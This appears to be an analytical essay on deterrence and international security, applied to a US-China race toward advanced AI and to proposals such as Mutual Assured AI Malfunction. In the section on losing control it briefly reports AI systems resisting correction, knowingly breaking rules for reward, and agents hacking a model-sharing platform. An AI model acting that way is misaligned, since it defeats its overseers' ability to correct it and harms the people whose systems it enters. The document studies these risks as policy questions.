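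Nuclear weapons could prevent wars without the studies finding a significant effect. Nuclear-armed pairs of states have existed for only a few decades, and very few of them are enemies, so there are few wars the weapons could have prevented. Suppose the data contain 800 yearly observations of such pairs and one war, the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. If similar pairs without nuclear weapons went to war in 1% of years, 8 wars would be expected, and seeing only one would be strong evidence that the weapons kept the peace. If the right comparison were 0.2%, only 1.6 wars would be expected, and seeing one would be unremarkable. The conclusion depends almost entirely on which non-nuclear pairs resemble the United States and the Soviet Union, and perhaps none do.

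A later re-analysis, *Does the bomb really embolden?*, objects that Bell and Miller used every pair of states in the world and treated them as too much alike. When it handles the differences between pairs in other ways, it does find a robust deterrent effect. It also casts doubt on Bell and Miller's finding that pairs with one nuclear-armed member have more low-level conflict. They had suggested that this happens because states take on wider interests once they have the bomb.

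The stability-instability paradox is the idea that a secure nuclear balance makes small wars more likely. If neither side could gain by launching a nuclear first strike, both may feel safe enough to fight with conventional weapons. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons "dramatically decreases" the chance of conventional war. The risk of nuclear war is the deterrent, as in Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. The evidence for the paradox is mixed. Bell and Miller, for instance, found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were neither more nor less belligerent than other pairs at low levels of conflict.

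Whether nuclear *superiority* is useful is a separate question. Two articles in the same 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* reached opposite conclusions.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, counting each side of each pair separately for a total of 52 observations. States with more warheads than their opponent got what they wanted a little over half the time, compared with about one time in six for states with fewer. He argued that a state with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run greater risks in a crisis.

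Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied about 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, most of them by states without nuclear weapons. Threats from nuclear states worked about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for other states. They think nuclear weapons are too destructive to be a believable way of taking territory or extracting concessions.

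Both results can be true, because Kroenig's definition of winning includes defending the status quo, which is easier than forcing a rival to give something up. Each study also has a selection problem. Nuclear states may make more ambitious demands, which would lower their success rate even if the weapons help. Kroenig's 52 observations come from only 20 crises, many involving the United States. If the United States usually won, the reason may be its large economy, large conventional army and many allies rather than its many warheads.

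Neither study supports the claim that superiority keeps the peace. Kroenig asked who won crises, and a state that expects to win may be more willing to start one.

### Peace after a war

Researchers can also start from pairs of states that have already fought, since these are clearly capable of war with each other. This excludes pairs such as Bolivia and Nepal.

Virginia Page Fortna studied 48 ceasefires between states from 1946 to 1997. She reported in *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) and *Peace Time* (2004) that agreements with more specific terms lasted longer. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all seemed to help. These measures mostly work by making a surprise attack harder and an accidental clash easier to explain. Lightly armed peacekeepers can do this even if they couldn't defeat either side.

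Reverse causation could have distorted this result in either direction. Governments might sign detailed agreements when they already intend to keep the peace, which would make the agreements look more effective than they are. They might also put more work into agreements when they expect the peace to be fragile, which would have the opposite effect. Fortna found more evidence of the second, so the agreements may have been more effective than a simple comparison suggests.

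In *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen argued that a ceasefire lasts if its terms match what both sides would expect from fighting on. War was more likely to resume when outsiders pressed the two sides to stop before the fighting had made those expectations clear. Once Werner and Yuen took this into account, they found little evidence that strong agreements helped. In an earlier study, Werner had also found that wars were more likely to resume when the balance of power shifted after the settlement.

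This is close to Powell's argument that war becomes more likely as the gap between power and benefits grows. But it does not show that monitoring is useless. Outsiders tend to send peacekeepers to the same wars they press the two sides to stop, so it is hard to separate the effects of peacekeeping from those of outside pressure with 48 ceasefires.

### Democracy and trade

None of these findings shows that threats are *necessary* for lasting peace. The important comparison for that question is with pairs of states that seem to stay at peace for other reasons.

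Democracies have hardly ever fought wars against each other. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), Bruce Russett and John Oneal argued that democracy, trade and shared membership of international organisations each make conflict less likely, even after allowing for alliances and the balance of power. Kosuke Imai and James Lo later calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to explain away the link between democracy and peace.

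Realists reply that a common enemy and American protection might explain why democracies did not fight one another. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa pointed out in *Polities and Peace* (1995) that the pattern is clear only after 1945, when most democracies were on the same side against the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union has been gone for 35 years, however, and the democracies of Western Europe have not resumed planning for war with each other. American troops are still in Europe, so American protection may still play a part, but the common threat was much weaker for most of that time.

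Gibler raises a different objection, that settled borders come before democracy. A country that does not fear losing territory needs a smaller army and is less likely to come under military rule, so settled borders could produce both democracy and peace. If he is right, democracy explains less of the peace, but threats do not explain more of it unless force settled the borders, as it sometimes did.

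The argument about trade is more relevant to relations between the United States and China, because China is not a democracy. Trade should make war more costly, but governments also avoid trading with countries they expect to fight. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated both effects together in 2004 and found that conflict reduced trade but that trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) that the effect of trade reappears if the model properly accounts for countries' size and the distance between them. Like their work on democracy, this is a claim about averages, and it allows for exceptions such as Britain and Germany, which were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

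### Whether the long peace could be luck

There has been no world war since 1945, and no major war between great powers since American and Chinese troops stopped fighting in Korea in 1953. Supporters of deterrence, democracy and trade all cite this long peace as evidence for their own explanation. But very large wars are so rare that a long gap between them may be due to chance.

If world wars broke out at random about once every 60 years, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one would be about 26%. Going this long without one therefore does not prove that the world has changed.

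Aaron Clauset did this calculation much more carefully in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). Using data on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, he found that a process that never changed could quite easily have produced both the terrible wars of the early twentieth century and the calm that followed. He estimated that the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically distinguishable from chance.

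If a real improvement would take another century to detect, failing to detect one now is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård used different methods in 2020 and did find a shift towards smaller wars, most likely in the mid-1960s, about twenty years after the first atomic bombs.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller found no evidence that wars had become less likely to escalate once they began. He also found that states used force against each other increasingly often, relative to their opportunities, until the end of the Cold War, after which the rate fell by roughly half. Nuclear weapons cannot easily explain that timing, because US and Soviet arsenals were largest while the rate was still high. Braumoeller gave more weight to international orders, which are groups of states that accept common rules. He thought these orders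 reduced conflict among their members but increased it between rival orders, as in the Cold War.

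## The case for an American or allied lead in AI

Lopsided pairs of states have fought somewhat less often than evenly matched ones, and advocates of an American lead in AI hope for a similar peace with a much wider gap. Their best-known argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. Others have made their own versions, and most of them share four premises:

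1. Advanced AI will make the state that controls it far more powerful than its rivals.
2. Some state will get there first, by a wide enough margin to matter.
3. If that state is the United States or a group of democracies, its lead will deter aggression or buy time to make AI safe.
4. A Chinese lead would do neither, and might let Beijing dominate the world permanently.

If all four premises are true, the United States and its allies seem to have good reason to hurry. The conclusion also depends on hurrying not itself causing a war or a disastrous accident, a fifth premise that advocates mention less often.

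Deterring aggression and gaining time for safety are different benefits. American AI can deter China only if it would make a difference in a war. Gaining time requires only a head start that the United States can use for careful testing, which could be worth having even without any military value.

### What the advocates want the lead for

Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay, that superintelligence would bring a "decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman AI would follow about a year later. He feared that if China reached superintelligence first, a stable totalitarian regime might rule the whole world.

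He wanted the lead partly because the United States could use some of it for extra safety work. Rendall and colleagues quote his remark that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He also expected Washington to negotiate from strength. Once China saw that it was going to lose, the United States would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and leave China's government alone. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. This plan combines compellence with an assurance. It is compellence because China would have to give up a programme it had already begun.

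Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. As quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, he wanted the coalition to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and to share the benefits of AI ("the carrot") with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the same terms. Those terms required rivals to stop competing, so Amodei was willing to bargain with them, but not over who would lead.

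According to The Decoder, the central demand of his later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs still found his view of good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic, and pointed out that the American president had just invaded another country. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that the coalition strategy would harm American security whatever one thinks of democracy, mainly because nobody knows how to control AGI.

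The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came closest to wanting superiority for its own sake. In 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, and the recommendation offered China nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites it as an example of the view that a government's main aim in AI should be to reach AGI first, so it should avoid rules that slow its own companies and try to slow its rivals. The paper rejects this view.

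### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

A decisive strategic advantage over China would require a way around its nuclear weapons. Fearon doubts that AI could provide one, as he explains in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

Fearon's main example of how nuclear weapons change conflict is North Korea. It has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it and has not been able to make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting some risk of nuclear war, as in Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". Better drones or a bigger economy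 do not settle who wins this kind of conflict.

To escape this situation, a state would have to destroy its rival's weapons before launch, stop them in flight or prevent the order to fire.

AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, and track mobile launchers by searching satellite images faster than any human team could. The defender can respond with decoys, hidden stores of weapons and bombers kept in the air. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters cannot reach them. Commanders could also make some choices by tossing a coin in private, so that even a superintelligence could not predict them.

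The attacker has to get nearly everything right. Suppose a rival has 100 hidden missiles and the attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6%. At 99% per missile it is only 37%, and a 90% chance of destroying them all requires about 99.9% per missile. A discovery that exposed every launcher at once would improve the attacker's odds, but one hidden software fault could ruin the whole attack. Nobody could rehearse such an attack against a real enemy, so Fearon does not see how even an advanced AI could reliably estimate its chance of success.

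Missile defence has to be almost perfect too. An opponent can overwhelm it with more warheads and decoys, use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon asks why smugglers could not bring in small nuclear devices, given that they get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

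Fearon mostly treats a first strike and missile defence separately, but an attacker would probably rely on both. If each of the 100 missiles had a 95% chance of being destroyed on the ground, and the defences had a 90% chance of stopping each survivor, the chance that none got through would be about 61%. AI that was far from perfect at both tasks could therefore weaken deterrence considerably. By choosing to attack, a state would still accept about a 39% chance of at least one nuclear explosion on its own territory.

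Hackers using AI might instead cut a government off from its missiles, or damage the weapons themselves, as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The government can isolate these systems more strictly from outside networks and protect its signals with codes printed on paper. Any break in communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the missiles or overthrow the government before the links were restored. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though he thinks such an AI might pose bigger problems than nuclear war.

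Some of these countermeasures are dangerous. A government that fears losing contact with its missiles may program them in advance or let a machine decide when to fire. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision, and think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Nuclear deterrence could survive an AI race and still become more likely to fail by accident, a risk Fearon also acknowledges.

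### Doubts about Fearon's argument

Countermeasures take time to build, and the defender first has to notice that it needs them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the collection, thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A country with few submarines and launchers might not be able to adapt that quickly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if nuclear powers merely believed that AI could find hidden weapons, they could move towards hair-trigger alert and take more ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, similarly argues in the volume from Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do.

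Rendall and colleagues also object to Fearon's suspicion of arguments about a superintelligence that nobody can yet describe, because a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who compare superintelligence to a god, and suggest that people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason not to be sure that Fearon is right, but it does not help the case for an American lead much, because a government can hardly plan its security around a weapon that nobody can describe.

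A lead could still matter in a conventional war. Better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons of its own. Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defender overall, because attackers must cross open ground, but he allows that whoever first exploits it on the battlefield may seize or hold some territory. This supports the more modest argument that the United States should not fall far behind in military AI, which does not require reaching AGI first.

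### How wide a lead would have to be

Even if advanced AI could defeat today's armed forces, the leader's rival would probably have advanced AI too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine progress as a series of numbered levels. A state at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15, but perhaps not one only slightly behind.

They think a wide lead would be hard to keep. A follower can train its own systems on the leader's published outputs, or steal the leader's model outright. On a five-level scale of computer security, leading AI companies reach about level two or three, and only level five would reliably stop a capable government that made the theft a top priority. A rival could also sabotage the leader's project. Others have proposed a deterrence regime based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

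Advocates of racing can reasonably reply that AI may start to improve itself. If AI gains one level of capability a month, a six-month lead puts the leader six levels ahead. If the leader's AI speeds up to ten levels a month before the follower's does, the same six-month lead grows to sixty levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast progress would also make it more likely that everyone loses control of the AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

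Theft would not necessarily close such a gap, because the thief would also need enough chips and skilled people to use what it stole. Still, neither government has consistently behaved as if a small lead would decide everything. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed Aschenbrenner's forecasts and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls, for example, did not fit the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

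The more power AI could give the winner over a nuclear-armed rival, the more the United States has to fear from a Chinese lead, and the more reason China has to stop the United States before it wins. The race is therefore most likely to cause a preventive war under the same conditions that make the case for racing strongest.

### Three ways to lose by racing

Rendall and his co-authors, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argue that a country that races to lead in AI may be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of its AI.

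At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. By racing, the United States could also draw in a competitor that might otherwise have stayed out. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race was constructed almost entirely by people associated with the United States. This evidence is limited, because a secret programme would leave few public signs. Mueller suggests that China may be content to follow closely, let the Americans reach AGI first and then put it to better use.

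Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take that risk again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. The two countries already have a dispute over Taiwan, and its large share of the world's advanced chip production gives them another reason to fight over it.

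Brundage fears a different route to war, a "flash war" in which each side's automated systems respond to the other's at machine speed and cause serious damage before anyone understands what is happening. In the similar "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading sent American share prices plunging within minutes. Existing hotlines might be too slow to stop a flash war. It could happen without AGI if generals handed over enough decisions to software, and competition pushes them to do so because the slower side may lose.

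Mueller, by contrast, thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. That evidence comes from wars in which people had time to think, so it may be a poor guide to fighting between machines. But Brundage has no example of an actual flash war either. Leaders who know about the danger can also keep people in charge of the most destructive weapons, though this would make those weapons somewhat slower to use.

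The third danger is that the winner cannot control the AI it has built. An AI system may learn to pursue goals its designers did not want, and a superintelligent one might resist correction. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Nobody knows how accurate such estimates are, but they are high enough to make the risk of losing control a serious objection to racing.

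Brundage says competition has already affected safety work. Companies used to hold some models back for many months, but more recently they have given outside testers only days or weeks. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage grants that companies may also have become more efficient at testing, but he thinks this cannot fully explain the shorter testing times, because they keep releasing models with known or easily discoverable faults.

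Aschenbrenner's healthy lead was meant to solve this problem. A country two years ahead can stop for a year without losing its lead, but a one-month lead is probably too short to allow a meaningful pause. Advocates add that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing down AI may also slow down safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as long with each model before a more powerful one replaces it. They also argue that testing achieves little if nobody can stop development when a model fails.

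A lead therefore improves safety only if the government is willing to give up some of it to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, a danger that Aschenbrenner's fear of Chinese totalitarianism does not cover.

### A case for speed without a winner

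The political scientist Sarah Kreps draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Brundage about speed. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because each government is unsure what its rival has and may assume the worst. Getting through it quickly would leave less time for a fatal misjudgement. AGI could then make crises safer, for instance by simulating how a rival would respond to a blockade and alerting leaders to effects they had not considered.

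Kreps's argument assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and the size of their computing facilities. This is its weakest point, because a state trying to win has reasons to hide such information. Kreps accepts that a government that is open about its AI may lose out to one that is not. She also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If Brundage is right that AI will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, the uncertain period will be short even without going faster, and going faster will save little time.

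Kreps wants AGI to be shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon for whoever gets it first. She does not argue for an American lead, so someone could accept her whole argument and still reject Aschenbrenner's.

### If only one side holds back

People who favour racing often accept many of these dangers but argue that restraint by one country would not remove them. On their view, if China races anyway, the world still faces most of the risk of an accident, and the United States has given away the lead. Stanley's phrase "unilateral disarmament" expresses the same thought.

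Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine this reply with a simple game. The table shows one country's payoffs. They attribute the numbers in brackets to advocates of racing. The other numbers are their own, which account for the risks of a race and doubts about a decisive advantage.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 (3) | 0 (0) |
| Race | 3 (4) | 1 (2) |

With the bracketed numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that this is no longer true with their own numbers. But in their table racing is still never worse than not racing, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. So a government that thought it had no influence over its rival should still race.

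Their case for restraint depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If there is a 40% chance that China will race when the United States holds back, holding back is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If American racing would raise that chance to 90%, racing is worth only 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so restraint is better. The two options are equal if American racing would raise the chance to only 60%. But if China is more than two-thirds likely to race even when the United States holds back, racing is always better under these payoffs.

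Much therefore depends on whether Beijing is already committed, which the public evidence cannot settle, and on how bad a race between two countries would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into their exact numbers, and mention that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, the 1 in the table should be replaced with a number below 0, and a country should hold back even if it is certain that its rival will race. They do not say whether they would draw that conclusion.

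### China's objection to any country's dominance

The Chinese government rejects the idea that any one country should dominate AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 declared that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposed exclusive groups formed along ideological lines that obstruct other countries' progress. Amodei proposed such a group a year later. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI might become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

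This position suits a country that has fallen behind and cannot freely buy the best American chips, and Beijing might drop it if China took the lead. But the objection does not depend on Chinese sincerity, because a decisive strategic advantage would create an extreme commitment problem. Future American presidents could withdraw Aschenbrenner's offer to leave China's government alone whenever they wanted. Amodei's coalition would find it even harder to reassure Beijing, because it aims partly to promote democracy, and China's leaders would have to expect it to threaten their rule.

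## Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening to disable it

China could threaten to disable an American AI project before it succeeds, rather than rely on an American promise of restraint, and Washington could make the same threat against a Chinese project. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by three Americans, proposes a deterrence regime based on such threats. It calls the regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

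Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The proposal relies on threats but not on superiority, because each side's project has to stay vulnerable to sabotage by the other. In that respect it is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's plan, although the paper that proposes MAIM also recommends that the United States stay competitive and keep advanced chips from spreading.

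### Why a state would threaten sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a government would have two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it, in which case the AI itself might endanger everyone, including the rival's allies.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say both dangers come mainly from what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer, as advocates of racing do, that a recursion could quickly widen the gap.

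Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis also doubted that governments would have the foresight to consider such aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. That is probably true, but having these options doesn't mean a president would use them. Mazarr reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most accounts, the Chinese do not see a moment of strategic defeat approaching. Chinese experts tend to see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, the fear that MAIM depends on is still weak in Beijing.

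The threatened measures escalate from espionage, through covert interference and cyberattacks, to open attacks on data centres. A government would begin with the milder measures, to warn its rival that it was approaching a limit and give it a chance to negotiate.

Hendrycks and his co-authors add measures to make this less dangerous. Governments would discuss in advance which activities would provoke which response. They would build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services, and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that a rival saw it as an escalation. Eventually, inspections would replace much of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will accept inspections only if they have a strong reason to, and that the threat of sabotage could provide one.

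The paper predicts that states will sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and it recommends making the resulting standoff more stable. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks combining the two has confused the debate. Someone could accept the prediction and still want governments to avoid the standoff.

### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

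| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the attack | The rival has used nuclear weapons | The rival is getting close to a capability it does not yet have |
| What the attack does | Destroys much of the rival's country | Delays or destroys an AI project |
| What each side must protect | Enough weapons to retaliate | Its means of sabotage, but not its AI project |
| Who must identify whom | The victim must know who attacked it | The saboteur must know which project is dangerous |
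| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify each other's restraint |

The most important difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is timing. A president who orders nuclear retaliation knows that an attack has happened, but sabotage under MAIM would be ordered on the basis of a forecast. Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from doing so.

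Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this description but deny that it counts against their proposal. Wildeford and Delaney had pointed out that retaliation would be less reliable than in the nuclear case, and that a victim might not know who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if it would never learn who was responsible. They prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

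The comparison with Iran is only partly reassuring, because Iran has no nuclear weapons, while sabotaging a Chinese or American AI project would mean attacking a nuclear power. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, even though the United States had thousands of warheads and China had none.

MAIM may require compellence (making a rival change what it is already doing) as well as deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion and would have to change course.

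For the threat to work, a government must be able to detect the forbidden project and recognise when it has exceeded a limit. Sabotage must have a good chance of stopping the project, and the rival must believe the government would risk it.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that the United States and China can't watch each other's AI projects closely enough for this kind of deterrence to work. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to track, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than its American counterparts, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts and across many laboratories, so spies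 would have too much to watch in too little time.

If China stockpiled chips to expand its cloud computing, another government might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Suppose analysts flag 90% of real bids but also 10% of ordinary projects. If 5 of every 100 large projects are real bids, analysts will flag about 14 projects, and only 4 or 5 of those will be real bids. A government that attacked every flagged project would hit about two harmless projects for each dangerous one.

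The analysts could wait for better evidence. If they then mistook only 1% of ordinary projects for bids but caught only half of the real bids, most of their alarms would be correct. But a government that believes missing one bid would lead to its permanent subjugation will not want to miss half of them. Arnold fears that each side would come to expect an attack from the other and try to attack first.

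Monitoring a rival's progress may be harder for Washington than for Beijing. Arnold thinks that American laboratories have lax security and that China's authoritarian system makes its laboratories harder to infiltrate, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models. Spying also creates suspicion, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal its work.

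Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency measures would reduce the danger. The reply is convincing if governments would sabotage each other's projects anyway. But if they would otherwise leave each other's data centres alone, a policy of attacking on suspicion makes a false alarm much more dangerous. The policy also gives each government a strong reason to hide the information it must reveal for MAIM to work.

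### Drawing a line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the line for sabotage. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were developing the next generation entirely on their own.

In practice, researchers may hand over their work gradually. Delaney calls even this line fuzzy and notes that the United States could keep adding computing power in steps too small to justify an attack, much like Schelling's child wading into the water. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly warns in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable.

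Abecassis objects that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. If so, states would have to draw the line earlier, at something a rival could detect in time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could help enforce an earlier line if drawing it at recursion proved too late. But an earlier line would forbid more research that looks harmless, and a government would find it harder to justify attacking such research.

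Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested, without specifying a threshold, that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A national blackout is also much easier to recognise than the point at which AI systems take over a research programme.

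Delaney offers a closer parallel in Russian flights near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would. A vague red line may therefore make a rival more cautious without stopping it completely. But the two sides may place the line differently, so the state that suffers the first act of sabotage may think it has done nothing wrong.

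### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but both countries are close to Iran and neither has nuclear weapons.

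In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal soon after it appeared. By Mazarr's later summary, they objected that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came might be able to block it.

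The two sides of this debate partly have different attacks in mind. Wrecking a country's whole AI industry would take hundreds of strikes, but delaying its leading project might take far fewer. Delaney counts a six-month delay as success, and that could matter a great deal if the countries are only months apart. But the saboteur would have to keep attacking while its rival moved equipment underground or divided the work among many sites.

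The threat of sabotage might not deter a rival even if the sabotage would work. Rehman and his co-authors, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, observe that a state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. A threatened state may therefore decide it might as well try.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, giving up is worth 0, and sabotage would waste an investment of 20. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, trying is worth 100 × (1 − s) − 20 × s, or 100 − 120s. The state will give up only if the chance of successful sabotage is above 83%. If the response were a nuclear attack that did 1,000 in damage, a chance above about 9% would be enough. Sabotage deters mostly by denial, so it has to be much more reliable than a nuclear threat.

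The threat works better if the target can gain something by complying. Hendrycks and Khoja want to aim it at especially risky methods such as recursion, which would encourage states to use safer ones. If slower research is worth 40 and rivals leave it alone, a state will prefer it once the chance that rivals will sabotage the riskier research exceeds 50%. If there is also a 30% chance that a rival will sabotage the slower research by mistake, again wasting 20, complying is worth only 22 and the threshold rises to 65%. The false alarms that Arnold worries about would weaken deterrence because they make compliance less safe.

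Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue, because protecting a project against sabotage would use up money and effort that could have gone into research. They also argue that a state that protected its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its belligerent intentions. This second argument is weaker, because a government that simply feared sabotage would protect its data centres too. Treating protection as proof of aggression could start the kind of spiral that Jervis described.

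### Whether a nuclear power would believe the threat

The mildest threats are the easiest to believe. Governments already carry out cyberattacks against each other, and a saboteur who stays anonymous runs less risk of retaliation. But cyberattacks and sabotage are also the least likely to stop a well-funded project, and the victim may mistake them for ordinary technical failures. Missile strikes would do more damage, but would be much more likely to start a war between nuclear powers.

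Delaney considers the example of China threatening an American project. China would have good reason to fear retaliation, especially if American leaders had publicly promised it. An attack could also look more serious than China intended, because the same data centres may support the economy and the armed forces. American leaders might doubt the threat, since China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little. Delaney thinks starting with small attacks could make later threats more believable.

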